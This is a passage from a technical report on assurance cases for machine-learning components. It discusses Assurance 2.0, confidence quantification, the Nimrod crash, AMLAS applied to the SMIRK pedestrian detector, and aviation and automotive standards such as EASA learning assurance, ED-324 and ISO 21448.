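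Evidence normally enters the argument in two steps. The first supports a claim about a measurement, such as "the network missed 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the test". The second leads from that claim to one the case can use, such as "the network misses at most 7% of pedestrians on country roads". This second step needs a side-claim that the test images are similar enough to conditions on those roads. Most cases for learned components are weakest at this step, and a diagram that connects the test report directly to the useful claim hides the weakness.

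Reviewers should also ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a good detector would pass a test 95% of the time, and a bad one would pass 60% of the time because the images are easy. A pass is only 1.6 times as likely from a good detector as from a bad one. If harder images reduce the bad detector's pass rate to 5%, a pass is 19 times as likely from a good one. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally expect reviewers to put numbers on this, and think a rough judgement of "low" or "high" is often enough.

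The search for defeaters ends when the case is *indefeasible*, meaning that reviewers are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts will remain, and for each one the reviewers consider how likely they are to have misjudged it and how bad the consequences could be. They may accept small doubts individually but not a large number of them together. For example, they might accept ten unresolved warnings from a program that analyses code, but not a hundred.

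To help find defeaters, a separate team can write a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false. The countercase succeeds if it raises even one strong defeater that the developers can't answer.

It is doubtful whether a case for a neural network can meet this standard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, write that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works. They are discussing conventional systems and leave machine learning to other papers, although they had presented Assurance 2.0 partly as a response to machine learning. Nobody has a near-complete understanding of how a pedestrian detector works. The dusk images were credible new information, and a reviewer of the original case had little reason to be confident that nothing similar would turn up.

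### What software can check

Yu and colleagues describe the four-stage review procedure in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) standard. Reviewers work out what the argument is, check that the diagram follows the notation's rules, check that it contains enough information, and then criticise the argument itself. In a long case, reviewers may spend so much effort finding the argument that they comment mainly on its presentation.

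Software is well suited to the second stage. In Assurance 2.0, it can also check whether the argument is logically valid, because the permitted steps are simple. It checks that the diagram is connected, that it has a single top claim and that every branch ends in something permitted, such as evidence, an assumption or a doubt that the reviewers have accepted. If all three conditions hold, the top claim follows from the premises.

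Programs can also check an assurance case for contradictions. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan et al., 2024) describes a method in which a language model translates claims into a formal representation and a logic program checks whether they are consistent. The check depends on a correct translation, but it might catch a case that restricts the detector to daylight in one branch and relies on it at dusk in another.

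None of these checks establishes that a premise is true. Software with access to the underlying files can test some premises directly, for instance by searching for images that appear in both the training and test sets, but it cannot establish from the files alone that the test images resemble roads nobody has photographed.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, put them in prompts, and had four language models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 gave the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind. The models found and described some real weaknesses, but they sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to be useful, and the researchers conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. Much more capable models have appeared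 since, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, not how many serious flaws the models missed.

According to *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), most methods for writing cases with a model rely on what the model already knows instead of on documents about the product. They therefore produce arguments that have the correct form but are unsound or do not match the facts. For example, a model could write that engineers tested the detector in heavy rain, because that claim is common in cases for detectors. In the paper's approach, the model retrieves the product's documents first.

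Other researchers use models to suggest defeaters, which is safer because a bad suggestion wastes only the time taken to reject it. Somebody still has to sort the suggestions, and experts disagree about which are good. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) tests whether software that compares texts numerically can rate the suggestions more consistently, though consistent ratings can still be wrong.

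In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific evidence to support these uses and concluded that "much remains to be demonstrated" before language models are fit for either. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) warns that people sometimes produce good cases because they struggle. An engineer who has to explain why the test images represent country roads may realise that they don't, but might miss the problem when approving a fluent paragraph written by a model. Bloomfield nevertheless expects that engineers will one day have to justify not using AI, just as they now have to justify using it.

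### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose the detector's case holds only if ten claims are all true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the assessor should be only about 60% confident that all ten are true, because 0.95^10 is about 0.60.

The claims may not be independent, since one careless labelling team could make several false at once. If the assessor doesn't know how the claims depend on each other, the safe method is to add the doubts. With 95% confidence in each of ten claims, the doubts add to 50%, so confidence that all ten are true is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% if no two can be false together, and 95% if they are always false together. To guarantee 95% overall, the assessor would need to be 99.5% confident in each claim.

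These figures measure belief in the argument, so a confidence of 60% does not mean that the car fails to brake 40% of the time.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer do so for general use, because the result for a large case is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument works. Their new method uses different formulas for different kinds of step. For example, when two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, they multiply the doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and automated analysis of the code gives 90%, the combined doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. They then multiply this figure by the confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are independent. If that is 90%, the final figure is about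 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

When the smaller claims cover separate parts of a problem, such as different hazards, the new method takes a weighted average of the confidence in each claim. This average can be too high. If an assessor is 99% confident in nine necessary claims and 50% confident in the tenth, the equally weighted average is about 94%, but the probability that all ten are true is at most 50%.

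Graydon and Holloway had found similar faults in earlier methods. They examined 12 techniques for calculating confidence and produced counterexamples to nine. The other three did not pass either, because their published examples were missing or unsuitable for the test.

Several techniques let strong evidence hide a serious problem. In one counterexample, a system had 21 hazards, and evidence strongly suggested that the developers had not controlled one of them. The system's safety score fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.079. An engineer could therefore raise the score by dividing hazards more finely.

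Another technique gave 89% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86%. A third technique used a questionnaire about the people who compiled the hazard log. One item was whether there was information on their competence, so two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could earn the top rating.

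Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because reviewers calculate confidence only after they have judged every claim true and dealt with every defeater. A reviewer would not accept a claim with a confidence of 50%, so the misleading average would never arise. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so near-total distrust of the hazard list would reduce confidence in safety to almost nothing. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the decision to accept the case depends on the reviewers' earlier judgements, and the numbers can only help a team decide where to look for more evidence.

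### The Nimrod crash and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*).

The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The review, quoted in *normalisation of deviance* in the *London Review of Books*, found that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

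Leveson is the best-known critic of the method. One of her main objections, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that has to show that its detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians, rather than find out when it fails, has a reason to test it in good light and stop when it passes, without trying it at dusk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that writing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

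Defenders of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible, but reject some other objections, such as the idea that developers only write safety cases at the end of a project. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave himself as wanting safety cases to be about "managing risk, not assuming safety". In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor notes that some companies present the same arguments to civil aviation authorities and to regulators that require safety cases, and sees no systematic bias in how assessors treat them. This is one person's impression, and Leveson's objection applies at least as much to the people who write safety cases as to those who assess them.

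Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous however it is regulated, and governments may require safety cases where the danger is greatest.

The Nimrod crash shows that an expensive safety case can be worthless, but it doesn't show that another method would have found the leak. Assurance 2.0 partly answers Leveson by requiring a search for contrary evidence. A team that believes its system is "safe anyway" could still record a few easy defeaters, refute them and stop, though an independent team writing a countercase would be harder to satisfy.

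### What studies have found

There is little research on whether assurance cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues note that the same is true of most safety activities. The existing studies of assurance cases mostly concern how people judge arguments.

In one experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students rated the strength of arguments on a five-point scale, some of them twice. A student's second rating typically differed from the first by between 0.6 and 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. The researchers' formula differed from the students' ratings by about the same amount. But the researchers had used the same ratings to set up the formula, and agreement between the formula and the students does not show that either judged the arguments correctly.

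In another study, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a different technique, the one that could give two incompetent engineers the top rating. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise later interviews in which practitioners were more sceptical and doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

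Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people reach similar results when they assess the same argument, and whether systems that earned more confidence later had fewer accidents. The second study would be difficult because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. In an easier study, researchers would plant known flaws in several assurance cases, such as test images copied from the training set, and count how many flaws reviewers found with and without Assurance 2.0 or a language model.

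## Gathering evidence while a model is specified, trained and tested

Developers have to collect some of the evidence for an assurance case while they build the model. If nobody records where the training images came from, for example, a reviewer may be unable to find out later. SMIRK's developers collected their evidence with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team uses a ready-made pattern to build a section of the safety argument.

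| Stage | Input | Activity | Main artefacts | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the learned component | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Turn them into measurable requirements on the model, then check these by expert review or simulation | Model requirements; validation results | The model requirements keep the intent of the original ones |
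| 3. Data | Model requirements | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements with reasons; three datasets; a log of how the team produced them; validation results | The data are good enough for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Learning | Model requirements; development and internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | The model; a development log; internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
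| 5. Verification | The model and its requirements; verification data | Test the model independently, prove properties of it, or both | Verification results and log | The model meets each requirement on data that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | The model; the system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system and environment; realistic scenarios | Install the model and test the whole system | A log of the model's likely errors; integration test results | The system still meets its safety requirements with the model in place |

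A team may go through the stages several times. If the model fails verification in bright sunlight, for instance, the team may return to the third stage and collect more sunlit images.

Hawkins and colleagues assume that safety engineers have already identified the system's hazards and given the component the right requirements. Evidence for that assumption belongs in the assurance case for the whole system. A team could therefore complete all six stages correctly for a pedestrian detector and still have an unsafe car if the original hazard analysis overlooked ghost braking.

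### From a safety requirement to a number

The second stage largely determines what a test result will mean. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, demonstrate it and the other stages on a detector for stop signs. They derive its requirements as follows:

1. Decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver.
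2. Estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them.
3. Work out how many video frames of each sign the detector must get right, given the frame rate and the rule by which the car decides that a sign is there.
4. Work out how far away the detector must recognise the sign, given the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road.

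The main resulting requirement is to detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. The detector must also report non-existent signs in fewer than 1% of frames and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The method is sensible, but Paterson and colleagues do not give an acceptable number of missed signs, an estimate of how many signs the car will meet or a frame rate, so a reader cannot tell why the figure is 95% rather than 90% or 99%.

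Doing the arithmetic would also show that the 95% figure is ambiguous. Suppose the car may miss one stop sign in 100,000 miles and meets 5,000 in that distance, so it may miss one sign in 5,000. If the 95% is an average over all frames, a detector could achieve it while missing one sign in 20 completely, which is 250 times too many. Whether the limit on false detections is acceptable also depends on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, the limit allows almost six false detections a minute, which is tolerable only if the car ignores a sign that appears in a single frame.

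Paterson and colleagues then replace the three requirements with one on the model, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This common score for object detectors rises when a detector finds more objects, makes fewer false detections and draws boxes more accurately. But a detector that finds 90% of stop signs and makes no other errors scores 0.90, so it would meet the model requirement but fail the safety requirement behind it, which is 95%. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to show that the chosen score satisfies all three original requirements, which should reveal the problem. The 2021 guidance had already warned against relying too much on a single measure.

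A second requirement covers *robustness*, the model's ability to cope with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The detector must reach the same score at various levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and on signs that are partly hidden or damaged.

### Four qualities of good data

The third stage turns the model requirements into requirements on the data. AMLAS teams consider four qualities:

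- *Relevance*: the data resemble what the system will meet in use. The stop-sign images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have.
- *Accuracy*: the labels and measurements are correct. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for eye disease whose errors fell by 30% when three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.
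- *Balance*: each class or group has enough examples. Data for a model that predicts acute kidney failure came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%), so its reported accuracy may not hold for women.
- *Completeness*: the data cover all the conditions in which the model must work.

Completeness is the hardest to achieve because each new type of condition multiplies the number of combinations the data must cover. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign in seven types of weather, at seven times of day and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A team can search its data for each one and may find, for example, that it has no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning.

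This search can only find gaps in conditions that somebody listed. The list for the stop-sign detector has four levels of rain and four of fog but omits falling snow. A team could collect images for all 1,728 combinations on that list, declare the data complete and release a detector that was never trained on images of falling snow. Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification of the list, which comes from discussions with experts, but the team has no similar automatic search to check it.

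The four qualities can also conflict. The stop-sign team has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. This makes the data more complete, but less relevant if the synthetic rain does not look like real rain.

### Why developers must not see the verification data

AMLAS requires three separate datasets. Developers train and tune models on the *development data* and compare candidates on the *internal test data*. Once they consider a model ready for release, an independent team tests it on the *verification data*.

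Developers who know which images a model fails on can usually find a version that gets those images right. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the new version may still fail on similar images. If the verification set contains one cyclist in fog, for example, the new version could get that image right and still fail on other images of cyclists in fog. The developers therefore should not know what the set contains. If they learn the details of a failure and retrain the model, the verification team needs new images to test the repair.

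The verification team also looks for realistic ways to make the model fail, so its data contain a higher share of difficult cases than ordinary driving does. The overall failure rate on these data is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on the road. Suppose a detector misses 20% of signs in fog and 2% otherwise. If half the verification images are foggy, it misses 11% of signs in the test. If only 2% of driving is in fog, it misses about 2.4% on the road. To estimate the road rate, the team has to weight the failure rate in each condition by how common that condition is in driving, and it needs many images to measure rare failures.

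### SMIRK's small world

Borg and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK. They believe this is the first complete use of AMLAS by anyone other than its inventors, although the inventors gave them a workshop.

SMIRK runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator. Its operating domain is a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. The car travels at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

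The simulator supplied eight human figures. Borg and colleagues simulated each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, distances and directions. Spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders represented everything other than pedestrians. The team trained the network on three of the figures and the cylinder, used two other figures for internal tests and kept the last three for verification. Engineers who had not helped develop the network led the verification.

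Some of SMIRK's requirements have better support than others. The requirement that the network must respond when a collision is less than four seconds away came from an earlier system, and Borg and colleagues checked it against braking distances at different speeds. The requirement to identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres came from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, and Hawkins and colleagues do not derive the figure there.

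Borg and colleagues say that they used a feasibility analysis and system tests to validate the requirement that the network detect 93% of pedestrians. But the network in those tests performed much better than required and rarely missed anyone, so the tests cannot show that a car would be safe with a network that misses 7% of pedestrians.

### The results and the cost of the guard

Borg and colleagues set the network's confidence threshold so that it made false detections in 0.1% of the development images, the most the requirement allows. On the internal test data, which contained unfamiliar spheres and cones, the rate was 0.42%. Without a separate test set, they would have believed that the network met the requirement.

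The safety cage is meant to catch such errors. Its main part is an *autoencoder*, a second network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learned to do this with the training images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar objects badly. If the difference between the original and the rebuilt image is too large, SMIRK treats the object as something other than a pedestrian. The results on the verification data show the effect of this guard:

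| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The guard rejected every cube and pyramid, which brought false detections below the limit. It also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose almost 18-fold, from 165 to 2,927.

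The last row of the table casts doubt on Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Their written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, but they apply a 3% limit in their results without explaining the change. With the guard, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The results also differ greatly between the three figures in the verification data:

| Figure | Images with the figure | Missed by network alone | Missed with guard |
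|---|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.08%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 (0.11%) | 87 (0.13%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

The child has the most misses, but 4,035 of them happened more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. Borg and colleagues checked the child separately because it was the most troublesome case, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres.

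They did not do the same for the construction worker, whose result is worse. Of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, the child accounts for 249 and the businesswoman for at most 87. That leaves at least 2,591 for the worker, or more than 8% of the roughly 30,700 images of the worker at that range. This does not formally break the 7% limit, which applies to pedestrians as a whole. But SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the overall average of 3.2% does not show the worker's higher miss rate.

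Borg and colleagues label the groups "male", "female" and "children", but each group contains only one figure in the verification data, so these results do not show that SMIRK is worse at detecting men. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the guard may have treated the worker's clothes as unfamiliar. Testing that explanation would require several figures dressed as workers, as well as male figures in other clothes.

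A wrong rejection is especially serious because once the guard has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. This policy makes sense for a traffic cone, but a road worker rejected by mistake could be killed.

The tests of the whole system did not reveal the problem. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but only four of them involved the worker. It never braked for a cube or other shape. The car still hit two pedestrians, both of whom started very close to it. It had slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second when it hit one of them, but was still moving at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second when it hit the other, a woman running towards it. Both tests count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid every collision.

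### From the simulator to the road

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits in their simulator. The scenery barely changes apart from the clouds. All pedestrians share one radar signature, and all shapes share another, simpler one. More realistic signatures, they accept, might have changed the system test results. They have not systematically analysed how much of the safety case would apply to a real car, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change the most.

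The verification was partly independent, because different people tested the network on figures it had never seen. But all three datasets came from the same simulator. If the simulator draws shadows wrongly, the network can learn from those shadows and still do well on a test that contains the same error.

Comparing simulators is one way to look for such errors. In earlier work, Borg and some of his colleagues ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and sometimes got considerably different results. When that happens, at least one simulator must be mispredicting what a real car would do. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that a simulator represents the real operating environment. SMIRK's developers largely avoid needing this evidence by making the simulator the operating environment, which a carmaker could not do.

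### Later uses and extensions

Paterson and colleagues list uses of AMLAS in other fields, on systems that detect wildfires, diagnose prostate cancer and recommend doses for patients with sepsis. In the sepsis project, the first two stages were a major challenge because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. The prostate team discovered only at deployment that the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This new hazard meant the team had to revise its original hazard analysis.

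The 2025 version of AMLAS has a more detailed deployment stage. The team now records its assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, then checks them on the final system. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs lighter software that stores the network's weights less precisely. This could make the detector less accurate, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer.

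*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for relying on manual work with little software support, and for focusing on development at the expense of monitoring in service. Paterson and colleagues themselves list open questions about how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the four data qualities on safety grounds. Both the stop-sign example and SMIRK are weakest on these points.

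*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to models, called agents, that learn by trial and error. An agent produces its own data as it acts, so the team cannot divide a fixed collection of images into three sets and instead writes three plans, for training, internal tests and verification. The four qualities then apply mainly to the simulator. For example, accuracy means that simulated objects move as real ones do, and balance means that the agent explores widely and returns to situations where it needs more practice.

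Imrie and colleagues use the example of a small simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. Because the agent controls the whole vehicle, they use the system's safety requirements for the model without translating them. This removes one source of error, but the wording of one requirement leaves another. Their hazard analysis found a substantial risk to the goods after a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The requirement is only that the vehicle will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 steps. A tester who timed each visit separately could pass a vehicle that made three visits of 15 steps, although its total of 45 is more than twice the dangerous amount.

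Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS for conventional models such as image classifiers, not generative ones such as large language models. Some newer driving systems combine the two kinds, using one vision-language-action (VLA) model to interpret camera images, process language and choose the car's actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable safety arguments for these models.

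## What aviation, road vehicle and other sector standards require

AMLAS helps developers collect evidence, but it does not specify how much is enough or which uses are too dangerous for a learned component. In regulated industries, authorities and standards committees make those decisions. Aviation's documents on AI are the most detailed, although most are still guidance or drafts.

### Learning assurance in aviation

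DO-178C relies on tracing every requirement to lines of code, which does not work for the weights of a neural network. EASA replaces this with *learning assurance*, in which an applicant (the company seeking approval) does planned work to show that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements, work on new data and be robust.

EASA sets out the method in the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. For a camera system that finds the runway for a pilot, the main steps would be:

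1. *Define the operating domain.* The applicant lists conditions such as visibility, brightness and the blur caused by vibration, with a range for each. Experts review the list.
2. *Set requirements for the data.* These cover the origin, accuracy, resolution and labelling of the images, and how well they represent the operating domain.
3. *Build the datasets.* The applicant must be able to trace every image to its source and repeat every operation performed on it. In safety-related uses, the test set may not share a single image with the sets used to train and tune the model.
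4. *Train the model.* The applicant records the settings and results, and shows that it can reproduce the training process.
5. *Verify the model.* Tests cover normal conditions, rare ones, noisy images, images from outside the operating domain and inputs designed to fool the network.
6. *Install the model.* The applicant shows that changes made to fit the aircraft's computer, such as storing the weights less precisely, have not spoiled the model's behaviour.

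Engineers call this process W-shaped. Conventional development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training.

If the system misses a runway in a blurred image, an engineer can follow the records back to the training data and may find that it contained too few blurred images, but cannot identify the weights that caused the miss. Because learning assurance traces how a model was built and doesn't explain why it gives a particular answer, developers have to rely more on testing than they do for ordinary software. EASA accepts that applicants may be unable to open the "black box" far enough, and expects them to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as changing the system's architecture.

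### Turning an error rate into a safety figure

Aviation engineers calculate a probability of failure for hardware, but for software they normally rely on a rigorous development process to keep errors acceptably rare. For learned components, however, EASA requires the applicant to derive a cautious estimate of the failure probability from test results when the safety assessment is quantitative.

The estimate should include a margin for the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in use. Suppose the runway finder misses 2% of runways in development and the applicant adds one percentage point for the gap, for a total of 3%. If the system reports "no runway" only after three misses in a row, and the misses are independent, it will make this report wrongly about 27 times in a million. If one smear on the lens causes all three misses,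 the figure stays at 3%.

EASA wants applicants to support the margin with a mathematical bound. One that it cites limits the gap to

√((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how complex a pattern the type of model can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With a million images, a d of 100,000 and a δ of 5%, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take about 12 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks.

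The applicant can instead use a separate test set to calculate a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. By a standard formula, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to limit the gap to one percentage point with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to the average error on images drawn from the same conditions as the test set, so it would not reveal a runway that the system misses on every approach.

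### Which uses remain excluded

Under the 2024 guidance, EASA will initially accept learned components only at level C or below on aviation's scale of severity, where level A is for catastrophic failures. In the landing analysis by Durand and colleagues, a wrong pitch reading is catastrophic, so a neural network could not supply pitch readings. Failure to detect the runway is "major", which normally corresponds to level C, so a network could be eligible for runway detection.

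The guidance also excludes:

- the most critical grades of air traffic control equipment, which has its own scales
- models that learn from unlabelled data, except at level D or its equivalents
- models that go on learning in service.

Applicants may not avoid these limits by assigning part of a learned component a lower level than the whole. EASA attributes the exclusions to its limited operational experience and the lack of accepted methods for the highest levels. It plans to revisit the exclusions.

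A second scale measures how much authority the AI has. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it can act while a person oversees it and can override it, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement. The 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the Concept Paper that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August.

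### From guidance to binding rules

The Concept Paper is not law, but *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that EASA uses the Concept Paper's objectives to write special conditions for individual projects. An applicant can therefore face binding requirements before any general rule exists.

EASA proposed the first general rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. These detailed specifications for trustworthy AI respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

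The specifications are generic, so EASA still has to connect them to its rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned to do this in a second proposal in 2026. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators that September lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work, but not the second.

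The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap sets out a strategy but no detailed certification rules. The agency wants to use existing procedures wherever they work, begin with less critical functions, and learn from real applications. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and at first will approve only learned AI.

In one early application, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. Without the network, this job needs an algorithm that takes much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is only level D. Collins gave the FAA details of the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would show compliance.

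This was a sensible but easy first case. The original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, so engineers can check the network against it as often as they like. They have no such reference for a pedestrian detector. The approval shows that a neural network can pass the FAA's existing process, but it does not show that the process can handle a network whose task nobody can specify.

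### The draft standard for both sides of the Atlantic

Manufacturers want a single standard that both regulators accept, as they have for ordinary software. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, has been working on one since 2019, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee drew on AMLAS, among other sources, and uses learning assurance and the W-shaped process.

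According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, the first version of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed in service. It will go no higher than level C, and the number of objectives will depend on how a failure would affect safety. It will not cover cybersecurity or human factors.

The draft's limits differ slightly from EASA's. For air traffic systems, the draft allows software at the second-highest of four assurance levels, which EASA's 2024 guidance excludes. A company could therefore follow the standard and still have EASA reject its application.

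The FAA has a deeper objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it considers the draft too focused on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished product. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model, and then show that the installed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
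- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its results
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

The FAA's concern is reasonable. SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS throughout, yet at close range their guarded network missed the construction worker far more often than other people. An assessor who checked only the process could have overlooked this, but would have found it by examining the model's behaviour for each type of pedestrian. The process records would still be useful for finding out why it happened.

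The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was still working through them and aimed to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases is due in mid-2027, so companies may have to apply the standard for about six months before they see how the committee would apply it.

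### Three standards for road vehicles

Carmakers have more published standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and grades the rigour required from A to D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can prevent an accident. Ghost braking would be hard for the driver to counteract. But a detector that mistakes a traffic cone for a person has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because its computer and code may both be working correctly.

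**ISO 21448**, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a system fault. Developers look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in which a system that works as designed still behaves dangerously. They sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They aim to make the known hazardous situations safe and to search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

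For SMIRK, the construction worker's appearance is a likely triggering condition. It was an unknown hazard until someone broke down the results by figure. The developers would now have to address it, perhaps by changing the rule that makes SMIRK permanently ignore an object after rejecting it once. They would also have to look for similar problems, for instance by simulating random combinations of clothing, posture and light.

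The standard requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk and targets for testing, but leaves the figures to them. One carmaker could allow one ghost-braking event per million kilometres and another could allow ten, if each could justify its choice.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, covers the learned component itself. A PAS is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard but must later revise, convert or withdraw. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, manage the data throughout its life, analyse the causes of errors and write an assurance argument.

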